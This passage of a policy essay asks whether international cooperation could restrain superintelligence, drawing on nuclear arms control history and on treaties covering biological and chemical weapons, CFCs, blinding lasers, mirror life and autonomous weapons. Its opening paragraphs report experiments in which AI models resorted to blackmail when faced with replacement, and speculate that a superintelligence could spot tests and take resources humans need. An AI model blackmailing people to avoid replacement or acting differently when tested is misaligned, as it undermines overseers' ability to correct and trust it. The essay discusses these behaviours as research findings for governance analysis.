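None of these experiments tested whether cooperation between states changes how a model treats people. Anthropic changed what a firm did to its AI, Kumar and colleagues changed what a model read about chatbot users, and the states in Payne's study were always rivals.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by running the replacement scenario with background news that the major powers were at war, and again with news that they had signed and kept a peace treaty. If the blackmail rate fell from 20% to 15%, they would need to run each version about 900 times to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They could also train two copies of a model on texts that differed only in how states treated one another, and compare how much trust in people each copy showed.

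Even a clear result might not apply to a superintelligence. Present models resemble an AI in the early, vulnerable period when fear of attack would matter most, because they depend on their developers' computers and cannot defend themselves. But a superintelligence could work out for itself how dangerous humans were, might drop habits it had picked up from stories, and would be better at recognising tests. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether their training methods will still work on more capable models.

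The experiments also test for blackmail, betrayal and escalation, which are responses to an opponent. An AI that did none of these things when threatened could still, once powerful enough, take the energy that people need to live, as Soares expects.

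## What the control of nuclear weapons shows

States would have to achieve cooperation before an AI could respond to it. Both sides of the dispute cite the history of nuclear weapons. States failed to put the bomb under common control before it spread, agreed to limit it while they were still enemies, and have so far avoided nuclear war.

### A world authority for atomic energy

The earliest attempt to put cooperation first came in 1944, before anyone had built a bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American bomb project and start negotiating international control, because he expected an arms race otherwise. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that Bohr mainly made Roosevelt think he might be a security risk, though Bohr believed he had made an impression on the president.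 The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japanese cities the following month.

In January 1946 the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, to study international control. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants, including David Lilienthal, who had run a federal power agency, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

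The consultants rejected the simplest plan, in which countries would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check on them. Acheson's committee agreed that this "offers little hope". Much of the work of making fuel for power stations is also a step towards a bomb, so inspectors would often have to guess what a country intended. The consultants instead wanted a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. Countries could still have power stations and do research under licence. If anyone else opened a uranium mine or a bomb-material plant, that alone would prove they were cheating.

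The Authority would also spread its plants around the world. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have a warning and could use the plants on theirs to respond, so the plan didn't rely entirely on trust. But the consultants also relied on the Authority supplying power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe note that such fuel is not possible.

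The Authority would take control of raw materials first, then plants, and explosives last. The United States could keep making bombs when the Authority began work. If the plan collapsed during the transition, the consultants wrote, Americans would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" (Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*). This arrangement reassured Americans but gave the Soviet Union a reason to object.

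### The Baruch Plan and the quarrel over order

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Before presenting it, Baruch made one major change, to its enforcement, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The consultants had left out penalties to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, but Baruch wanted punishment to be certain, with no great power able to veto it.

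Zaidi and Dafoe think he changed more than that. He left mining and refining to private industry, and he insisted on a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step. The United States would learn an important Soviet secret before revealing many of its own, and could still withdraw. But the original report had also put raw materials first, so the Soviet Union might have raised the same objection to it.

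Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946 and told the delegates they had to choose "World Peace or World Destruction". In his speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, he said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Measures to check compliance could come later. He insisted on keeping the veto "in any circumstances" (N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*). In July he said the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, since only cooperation among nations could guarantee control (N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*).

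| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up the Authority and survey the world's uranium | Ban the bomb and destroy all stocks |
| Later step | The United States gives up its bombs | States work out how to check compliance |
| Punishment | No great power can veto it | National laws, plus a Security Council whose permanent members keep their veto |
| If the deal collapses halfway | The United States still has bombs and knows more about Soviet uranium | The United States has no bombs and cannot tell whether anyone else is building them |

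Whichever side went first would be worse off if the other then stopped. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, compared the American plan to a card game. He said the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

This was a commitment problem like the one in the bargaining model of war, except that the agreement itself would have caused the shift in power. Smaller steps would have reduced the damage from any single betrayal. But the Soviet Union had few secrets to trade, and it could not take back a secret once it had revealed it.

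The argument over the veto may have mattered less than either side thought. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power violated the treaty, cooperation at the UN would break down anyway. The other countries could then respond as they chose, including by going to war.

At the end of December 1946, the Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

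### Whether the plan could have worked

Historians generally doubt that Stalin would have accepted any international control. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

The Department of Energy concludes that neither side showed any willingness to change its position. But documents from Stalin's papers, which the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that the Soviet position changed slightly. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his country seemed to oppose any checks on compliance. Foreign Minister Molotov then suggested permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved the proposal in November. Holloway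 does not think this means they wanted an agreement or thought one was possible. He thinks Stalin was trying to stop the United States from gaining politically from its nuclear monopoly, and that offering a reasonable-sounding alternative helped.

American support was also weak. Many officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and expected the American monopoly to last many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and the industry to catch up soon. Two of the government's scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb only slightly later than that, in 1949.

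Inspection created a further difficulty. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have seemed a mortal threat to the Soviet Union, partly because they could have shown American bombers where to strike. The Soviet Union had reason to worry, since several American generals favoured using force to stop it from getting the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war. Some people now propose sabotaging AI projects for similar reasons.

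Historians disagree about how sincere Baruch was. Some think he designed the plan as propaganda. Others emphasise his vanity, since he refused to be a "messenger boy" for Acheson and Lilienthal. They also disagree about how much the discovery of Soviet spying damaged American trust. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

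Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had several causes and that better diplomacy would probably not have prevented it. Success would have required much bigger changes, such as a Soviet Union content to be the junior power, fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia, or leaders far more worried about an arms race. They caution that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

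Their conclusion gives some support to the view that states must settle their main quarrels before they can control a dangerous technology. Groves went further and thought the United States could give up the bomb only once the world had effectively outlawed war, which he did not expect. That never happened, but states later reached much less demanding agreements.

### Agreements between enemies

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Their leaders had sometimes waited hours for each other's messages, so the next year they set up a direct "hotline". They also agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad, because they could not agree on inspections.

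| Agreement | Year | Years after the first bomb | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 1963 | 18 | Linked the two governments directly |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | 18 | Banned all but underground tests |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968 | 23 | Barred most countries from getting the bomb |
| First strategic arms agreements (SALT I) | 1972 | 27 | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers and limited missile defences |
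| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1987 | 42 | Eliminated a whole class of missiles based on land |
| START | 1991 | 46 | Limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers |
| New START | 2010 | 65 | Limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads |

The United States and the Soviet Union did not have to be friends to make these agreements. When the United States signed the NPT and SALT I, it was fighting in Vietnam against forces that used Soviet weapons. The early agreements worked partly because each country could check on the other from outside, for example by counting missile silos with satellites. The two countries did not accept regular inspections of each other's missile sites until the 1987 treaty.

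The NPT allows the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China to have nuclear weapons, and they promise to work towards disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire the bomb, and in return they can have peaceful nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check that these members do not divert nuclear material to weapons. This system is much weaker than the one the consultants proposed in 1946, because countries keep their own uranium and plants.

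The system has had serious failures. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

Even so, the bomb has spread much less than people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today. South Africa built a few bombs but later dismantled them. People generally give the NPT some of the credit, as Yudkowsky and Soares note in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to their book. American promises to defend allies probably helped too, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

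The number of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and is now about 12,000. It kept rising for 14 years after SALT I, and most of the reduction came as the Cold War ended or afterwards. This history suggests that enemies can agree on hotlines, test bans and some limits, but that deep cuts are much easier when relations improve.

### After New START

New START expired in February 2026, leaving no treaty that limits American and Russian nuclear weapons. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow offered to keep observing the limits after the treaty expired, but that Washington was not interested. President Trump wanted a new agreement that included China.

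There was reportedly an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*). In July a Russian diplomat, Gennady Gatilov, said the United States had confirmed that it was ready to quickly put more warheads on its missiles and bombers, and to convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons (Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*). In September the Kremlin said talks on a replacement treaty should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

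On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Their declaration included no steps to limit nuclear weapons (Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026)). It set no timetable and did not mention the wars in Ukraine or Iran (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). If a superintelligence looked for evidence of what humanity wants, as Carayannis and Draper hope, it could read about those wars as well as the declaration.

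China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, so China has less reason to accept a limit (AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026)). China has traditionally said it will not negotiate until the other two make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi did not repeat this condition in his statement before the meeting. But Trump said China still wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons.

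In 1946, the Soviet Union was behind in nuclear weapons and did not want an agreement that would keep it there. A country that is behind in AI could object to a capability cap for the same reason. A cap that every country had already reached would be easier to accept, because it would not leave anyone permanently behind.

### Survival without prior agreement

People who reject the cooperation-first claim can point out that Baruch's warning was wrong, because the world survived without the peace he called for. Rivals built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, learned to deter one another, and negotiated limits afterwards. If states survived the bomb without agreeing first, perhaps they can survive superintelligence too.

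The record on nuclear weapons is less reassuring than it sounds. The United States, the only country to use them in war, did so within weeks of its first test, when no other country had any. The lack of peace did not lead to a nuclear war between the superpowers, but if the world had been at peace in 1945, the bomb would not have destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August.

Others argue that the world was lucky. During the Cuban missile crisis, by some accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and another officer talked him out of it. In 1979 a training exercise showed up on American warning computers as a Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles.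 In 1995, after the Cold War, Russian forces briefly took a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible attack.

It is hard to know how close any of these incidents came to causing a war. Petrov's superiors might not have ordered a launch even if he had told them the attack was real, and American officers discovered their 1979 mistake within minutes. Warning systems failed repeatedly, but people and other checks caught the failures.

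Survival alone is only weak evidence that nuclear rivalry was fairly safe. The world has had at least two hostile nuclear powers for 77 years. If the risk of nuclear war was 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long was about 93%. If the risk was 1% a year, the chance was still about 46%. Someone who thought these two levels of risk equally likely in 1949 should now think the lower one is about twice as likely as the higher one.

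Later cooperation may also have helped the world survive. The hotline, the test ban and the NPT came after the bomb had spread, which was too late to fit the cooperation-first claim, but they could still have reduced the risk of nuclear war between the superpowers.

Superintelligence may differ from nuclear weapons in this respect. Countries had 18 years between the first bomb and their first important agreements to limit its dangers. A warhead does not make plans, copy itself or resist people who want to dismantle it, so governments could learn from a crisis and negotiate afterwards. They might not have that chance if a misaligned superintelligence could defeat humanity within months. If AI changed the world more slowly, as Kapoor and his colleagues expect, countries might be able to learn and negotiate much as they did with nuclear weapons.

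The history of nuclear weapons therefore refutes a general rule that states must jointly control a dangerous technology before it spreads or face destruction. The claim about superintelligence could still be true, because it depends on how an AI would behave and how quickly. The nuclear case shows most clearly that states can reach useful narrow agreements without first ending their rivalry.

### What researchers on AI governance conclude

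Scholars of AI governance often treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), but some also find it encouraging that governments seriously considered such a radical idea. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that a frightening technology and a sense of crisis can turn an extreme proposal into official policy, but that support for it may be cynical or short-lived. In 2024, Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the consultants' idea of international control and applied it to AI.

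Spies stole important information from the wartime atomic bomb project despite its extraordinary security. The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI secrets to leak too, which would keep rival teams close behind the leader and leave little time for safety research at the end. He therefore rejects plans to postpone that research until powerful AI is almost ready.

Other writers think the partial agreements are better models than the Baruch Plan. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the NPT, its inspections and the ban on chemical weapons as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. ControlAI, a campaign group, emphasises in *Cold War to Code War* that the SALT talks produced agreements between bitter rivals. The blogger Signore Galilei suggests in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible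 than targeted controls.

Several differences could make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy relies on well-defined techniques and on specific materials that only some countries have. Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies lead AI development, that AI is already valuable throughout the economy, and that its dangers are harder to see than a destroyed city. They also note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate, whereas there is no obvious point at which more powerful AI stops being useful. A country might therefore accept fewer warheads than its rival but not weaker AI.

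Some differences make AI easier to control internationally than nuclear weapons. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, while several countries now have advanced AI. Zaidi and Dafoe also think that today's great powers know more about one another, and have more compatible economic systems, than the United States and the Soviet Union did.

The draft treaty by Yudkowsky and Soares borrows from several nuclear agreements. It would ban superintelligence and create an international agency with inspectors, much like the IAEA. The agency's 15-member council would include the five permanent members of the Security Council but give none of them a veto, a condition the Soviet Union rejected in 1946.

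The treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose would also have to succeed more completely than the NPT, which many people consider a success even though four countries outside it have the bomb. They think a single superintelligence built by a country outside their treaty would be as dangerous as a full-scale nuclear war.

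## What agreements on other technologies show

Governments and scientists have tried to restrain many technologies besides nuclear weapons, and several of those attempts failed. The attempts differed in how useful the technology was, how easy it was to spot cheating, and whether the agreement came before or after people began using the technology.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. His advisers thought germs were unpredictable weapons that added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that poorer countries could copy them cheaply. The United States therefore gave up little by supporting the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Members promise not to develop, make, acquire or stockpile biological weapons, which Japan had already used in China in the 1930s and 1940s. *With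 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) reports that the convention now binds 189 countries but has no independent body to inspect them.

A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. An organisation called Biopreparat, which ran supposedly civilian laboratories and factories, helped develop weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments began to understand how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

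Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat official who also defected, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. They assumed the Americans had just hidden their programme better. This was a security dilemma in which one side had disarmed but could not prove it. Inspections might have corrected the Soviet mistake, though Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons anyway.

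Negotiators tried to add an inspection system to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Inspection is difficult because the same equipment can grow germs for vaccines or for weapons.

Talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention continue, and compliance is one of seven topics. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after their August session, members had only five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations for a conference in 2027. They had made progress on a body to follow new science but remained deeply divided over export controls. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that in December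 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance. Verification may be getting harder. Sabra, Frieß and colleagues argue in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* (2026) that existing rules are falling behind as more biological design happens in software, which inspectors cannot count or lock up as they can flasks of germs.

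### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, more than 80 years after armies first used poison gas on a large scale. Unlike the biological convention, it has inspectors. Members must declare and destroy their stockpiles, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they do. The OPCW says its inspectors stay at a destruction plant continuously, watch the process on cameras and review the plant's records. They also visit ordinary chemical factories. A member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, although none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

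In July 2023 the United States, the last country with declared chemical weapons, finished destroying its stockpile, 11 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline. By then inspectors had confirmed the destruction of 72,304 tonnes, and 193 states had joined the convention, leaving four outside, according to the OPCW (2023).

But inspectors could confirm only the destruction of weapons that governments had declared. The Journal noted at the time that some states were believed to keep secret reserves, and Syria did keep them. In August 2013 a gas attack at Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of civilians. The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'* describes the deal that followed, in which Bashar al-Assad's government averted American air strikes by agreeing to give up its chemical weapons. Contractors eventually destroyed everything it had declared,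 but international investigators later found that Syrian forces had kept using gas, including sarin in 2017.

Assad fell in December 2024. A team the OPCW sent to Syria in May 2026 found undeclared chemical weapons, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta (Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)). The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026)). In August it verified the destruction of 42 undeclared bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026)). Inspectors had suspected for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they needed a cooperative government to find these weapons.

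Russia may also have cheated. It finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, and the next year someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a nerve agent called Novichok. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it.

The convention has still done a great deal of good, because destroying most of the world's chemical weapons makes large gas attacks much less likely even if a few governments cheat. A ban on superintelligence might not offer similar protection if a single hidden project could cause a catastrophe.

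### Ozone and climate

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Companies had been making CFCs since the 1930s, first for refrigerators and later for spray cans and foam. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and they soon agreed to phase them out completely. Every UN member has joined. Countries have stopped making and using nearly 99% of the substances the protocol covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

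Several things made phasing out CFCs easier. Few companies made them, and one, the American firm DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply. The big producers could also develop substitutes, so a rule that forced every customer to switch would give them a new market. From 1991 a fund paid the costs of developing countries, which also had ten extra years to comply.

The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that such restrictions can change a country's incentives completely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying out saves a country 3 units but loses it 10 units multiplied by the share of its trading partners that have joined. The country then does better to join once more than 30% of its partners have. If half have joined, for example, staying out loses it 5 units in trade to save 3. The restrictions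 turn a prisoner's dilemma into something more like a stag hunt, in which each country wants to join if enough others do.

Governments report their own CFC production, but scientists can check the total by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, a rise they had detected without factory inspections. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after Chinese authorities took action.

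Climate agreements have achieved less. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and China had no limit. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, which lets each country choose its own target and sets no penalty for missing it. The United States has left it twice, most recently in January 2026. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990.

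Fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy, so giving them up is much more expensive than replacing the gas in refrigerators, and there are far more producers to persuade. Cheating is a smaller problem, because other countries can estimate a country's emissions fairly well from its fuel use. Cheap solar panels and batteries have probably done more to slow the growth in emissions than the threat of penalties for breaking a treaty, which suggests that better substitutes can partly make up for a weak agreement.

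### Bans made in advance

States have sometimes banned a weapon before anyone deployed it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to put nuclear weapons in orbit or on the moon. Both nuclear weapons and satellites already existed, but nobody had combined them. The treaty provides no means of inspecting satellites, although countries can track one another's launches.

No country is known to have broken the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The superpowers gave up little by accepting it, since missiles on land and in submarines were cheaper, more accurate and easier to control than bombs in orbit. The Soviet Union did deploy a missile that could travel part of the way around the Earth before coming down, but the United States decided this was not a violation because the missile would not complete an orbit. In 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy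 satellites. Russia denied it, but vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company had just begun advertising such a weapon, and the United States cancelled a laser rifle the same month the ban was adopted. Nobody checks compliance, yet no army is known to have used blinding lasers widely. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and temporarily dazzle people, so they gave up only one particularly cruel use of a technology they wanted to keep.

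Earlier attempts to ban weapons in advance did much worse. At the Hague in 1899, European powers promised not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread poison gas. In 1915, with the war in France deadlocked, Germany released chlorine from cylinders instead of shells, and both sides were soon using gas shells as well. Another 1899 declaration banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. Several major powers refused to sign its renewal in 1907, and within a decade all of those powers were bombing from the air.

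### Restraint led by scientists

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that such experiments, which had begun only a couple of years earlier, might accidentally create dangerous bacteria. Researchers generally observed the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US government turned their recommendations into rules for the laboratories it funded, then loosened the rules over the following years as the danger came to seem smaller than people had feared.

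The pause was short, few laboratories could do the work, and most of them depended on public money, which gave funders an easy way to enforce the rules. Hardly any industry existed yet to object. But the organisers left biological warfare off the agenda, and the Soviet Union, which saw a military advantage in the same techniques, was then starting to use them in its secret weapons programme.

A more recent warning concerns mirror life. Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, and living things mostly use one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants.

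In 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned against creating mirror organisms, and researchers in many countries took up the issue, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. One of the 38, Kate Adamala, gave up her own attempt to build a mirror cell. The warning came unusually early, since *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that mirror life could be created in 10 to 30 years.

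Broad agreement that creating mirror life would be a mistake has not yet produced a binding ban. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want to prohibit the research or restrict it heavily. It is hard to decide what to restrict, because individual mirror molecules could make good medicines, but the same research could bring a whole organism closer. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) therefore finds that preventing mirror life is harder than it sounds, even though one synthetic biologist says "pretty much everyone agrees" that it shouldn't be created.

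### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which they also used to ban blinding lasers. The convention has 128 members, any of which can block a decision. Guterres wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026.

In November 2026, countries met in Geneva for a week to decide whether to start negotiating legal rules on AI weapons. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed the negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

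1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
3. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, members discussed negotiating an "instrument" that would include prohibitions but might not be binding.
4. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions had gone.

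Members of the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to the last version. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement but accepted that people could take a more negative view. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that campaigners mainly blamed Russia, which, like the United States, wants more freedom to develop autonomous weapons. Campaigners also say that armed drones that can strike on their own have already appeared in some wars, though not yet in large numbers.

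Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, without the countries that object. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, but both greatly reduced the use of these weapons for a time. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, however, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left the mine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty among willing states can do some good without the major powers, but it would not stop a major power from building a superintelligence.

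### Comparing the cases

The table describes each technology as it stood when people reached or sought an agreement. The judgements are rough. The last row shows how superintelligence compares.

| Technology | Military or commercial value | Makers | Ease of detection | Substitutes | Timing of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas shells (1899) | Unclear, then high in wartime | Few | Hard before use | Explosives | Before use | Both sides used gas in the First World War |
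| Biological weapons | Low for the US, higher for the Soviet Union | Few | Hard | Nuclear weapons | After use | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons | Fairly low | Several | Easy if declared, hard if hidden | Conventional weapons | After use | Declared stocks destroyed, some cheating |
| CFCs | Moderate | Few | Easy | Available within years | After wide use | Nearly complete phase-out |
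| Fossil fuels | Very high | Very many | Easy | Partial but improving | After wide use | Emissions well above 1990 |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Low | Two | Moderate | Missiles on Earth | Before use | None known |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Few | Hard before use | Other weapons | Before wide use | No known wide use |
| Recombinant DNA | High for science | Few | Hard, but funders had influence | Safer experiments | Soon after the first experiments | Short pause held |
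| Mirror life | Low so far | None | Probably hard | Mirror molecules | None binding yet | Not yet created |
| Autonomous weapons | High | Many | Hard | Remotely controlled weapons | None binding yet | More talks until 2028 |
| Superintelligence | Possibly enormous | Few at present | Mixed | Less capable AI | None yet | Unknown |

**Value and substitutes.** The agreements that worked best asked people to give up something they could do without or soon replace. Superintelligence seems harder to give up, because a government might expect it to bring unmatched wealth and power. Less capable AI could replace it for many purposes, such as designing drugs, but probably wouldn't satisfy a government that wants to dominate its rivals.

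The comparison changes if nobody could control the system. Mirror bacteria would make a poor weapon because they would infect the attacker's own population. If MIRI's researchers are right, a superintelligence would likewise destroy the country that built it. This would affect governments' decisions only if they believed it, and so far experts agree much less about superintelligence than about mirror life.

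**Number of makers.** Having few makers helped countries phase out CFCs, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from violating the ban on biological weapons. Only a few companies can currently train the most advanced AI, and they depend on even fewer chip manufacturers. In this respect, AI is more like CFCs than fossil fuels. Countries in an agreement might withhold chips from those outside it, as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined. This advantage will shrink if training becomes cheaper.

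Easy detection is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agreement to work. The ban on blinding lasers has held without inspections, while fossil fuel emissions remain too high despite climate agreements, even though everyone can see the problem. Checking seems to matter most when a technology is valuable enough to tempt a government to cheat and harmful enough for others to fear it. Superintelligence would probably be both. Large data centres are hard to hide, but what happens inside them is easier to conceal, so violations of an AI agreement would be harder to detect than a CFC leak but easier to detect than a secret germ laboratory.

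Agreements also benefit from a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned. A bomb is either in orbit or not, but companies may approach superintelligence gradually, through the same work that improves their ordinary products. Mirror-life researchers face a milder version of this problem.

These cases are too few to show how much each factor matters. The factors also tend to occur together, since a valuable technology usually attracts many makers. And the choice of cases can determine the answer. Someone who looked only at orbital weapons and blinding lasers would conclude that bans made in advance always succeed, but including the two declarations of 1899 lowers the success rate to half. If every ban had an even chance of success, two bans would both succeed a quarter of the time.

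Hindsight can mislead too. CFCs now seem easy to replace, but in the early 1980s their makers said good substitutes were years away. People may similarly be wrong about which features of AI will help or hinder an agreement.

### Whether agreement or trust came first

States agreed to restrict gas shells, orbital weapons and blinding lasers before these weapons were in wide use. They acted on biological weapons, chemical weapons, CFCs and fossil fuels only afterwards. Both groups include successes and failures, so the timing of an agreement does not determine whether it succeeds.

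The late agreements succeeded where people could still repair the damage. Governments could destroy old chemical weapons, and the ozone layer could recover once people stopped making CFCs. The damage from a misaligned superintelligence might be irreparable, so an advance agreement matters more here than it did for CFCs. But history gives little reason to expect advance bans to hold on technologies that governments think could win a war. The clearest test among these cases is the promise not to use gas shells, which lasted less than a year of fighting.

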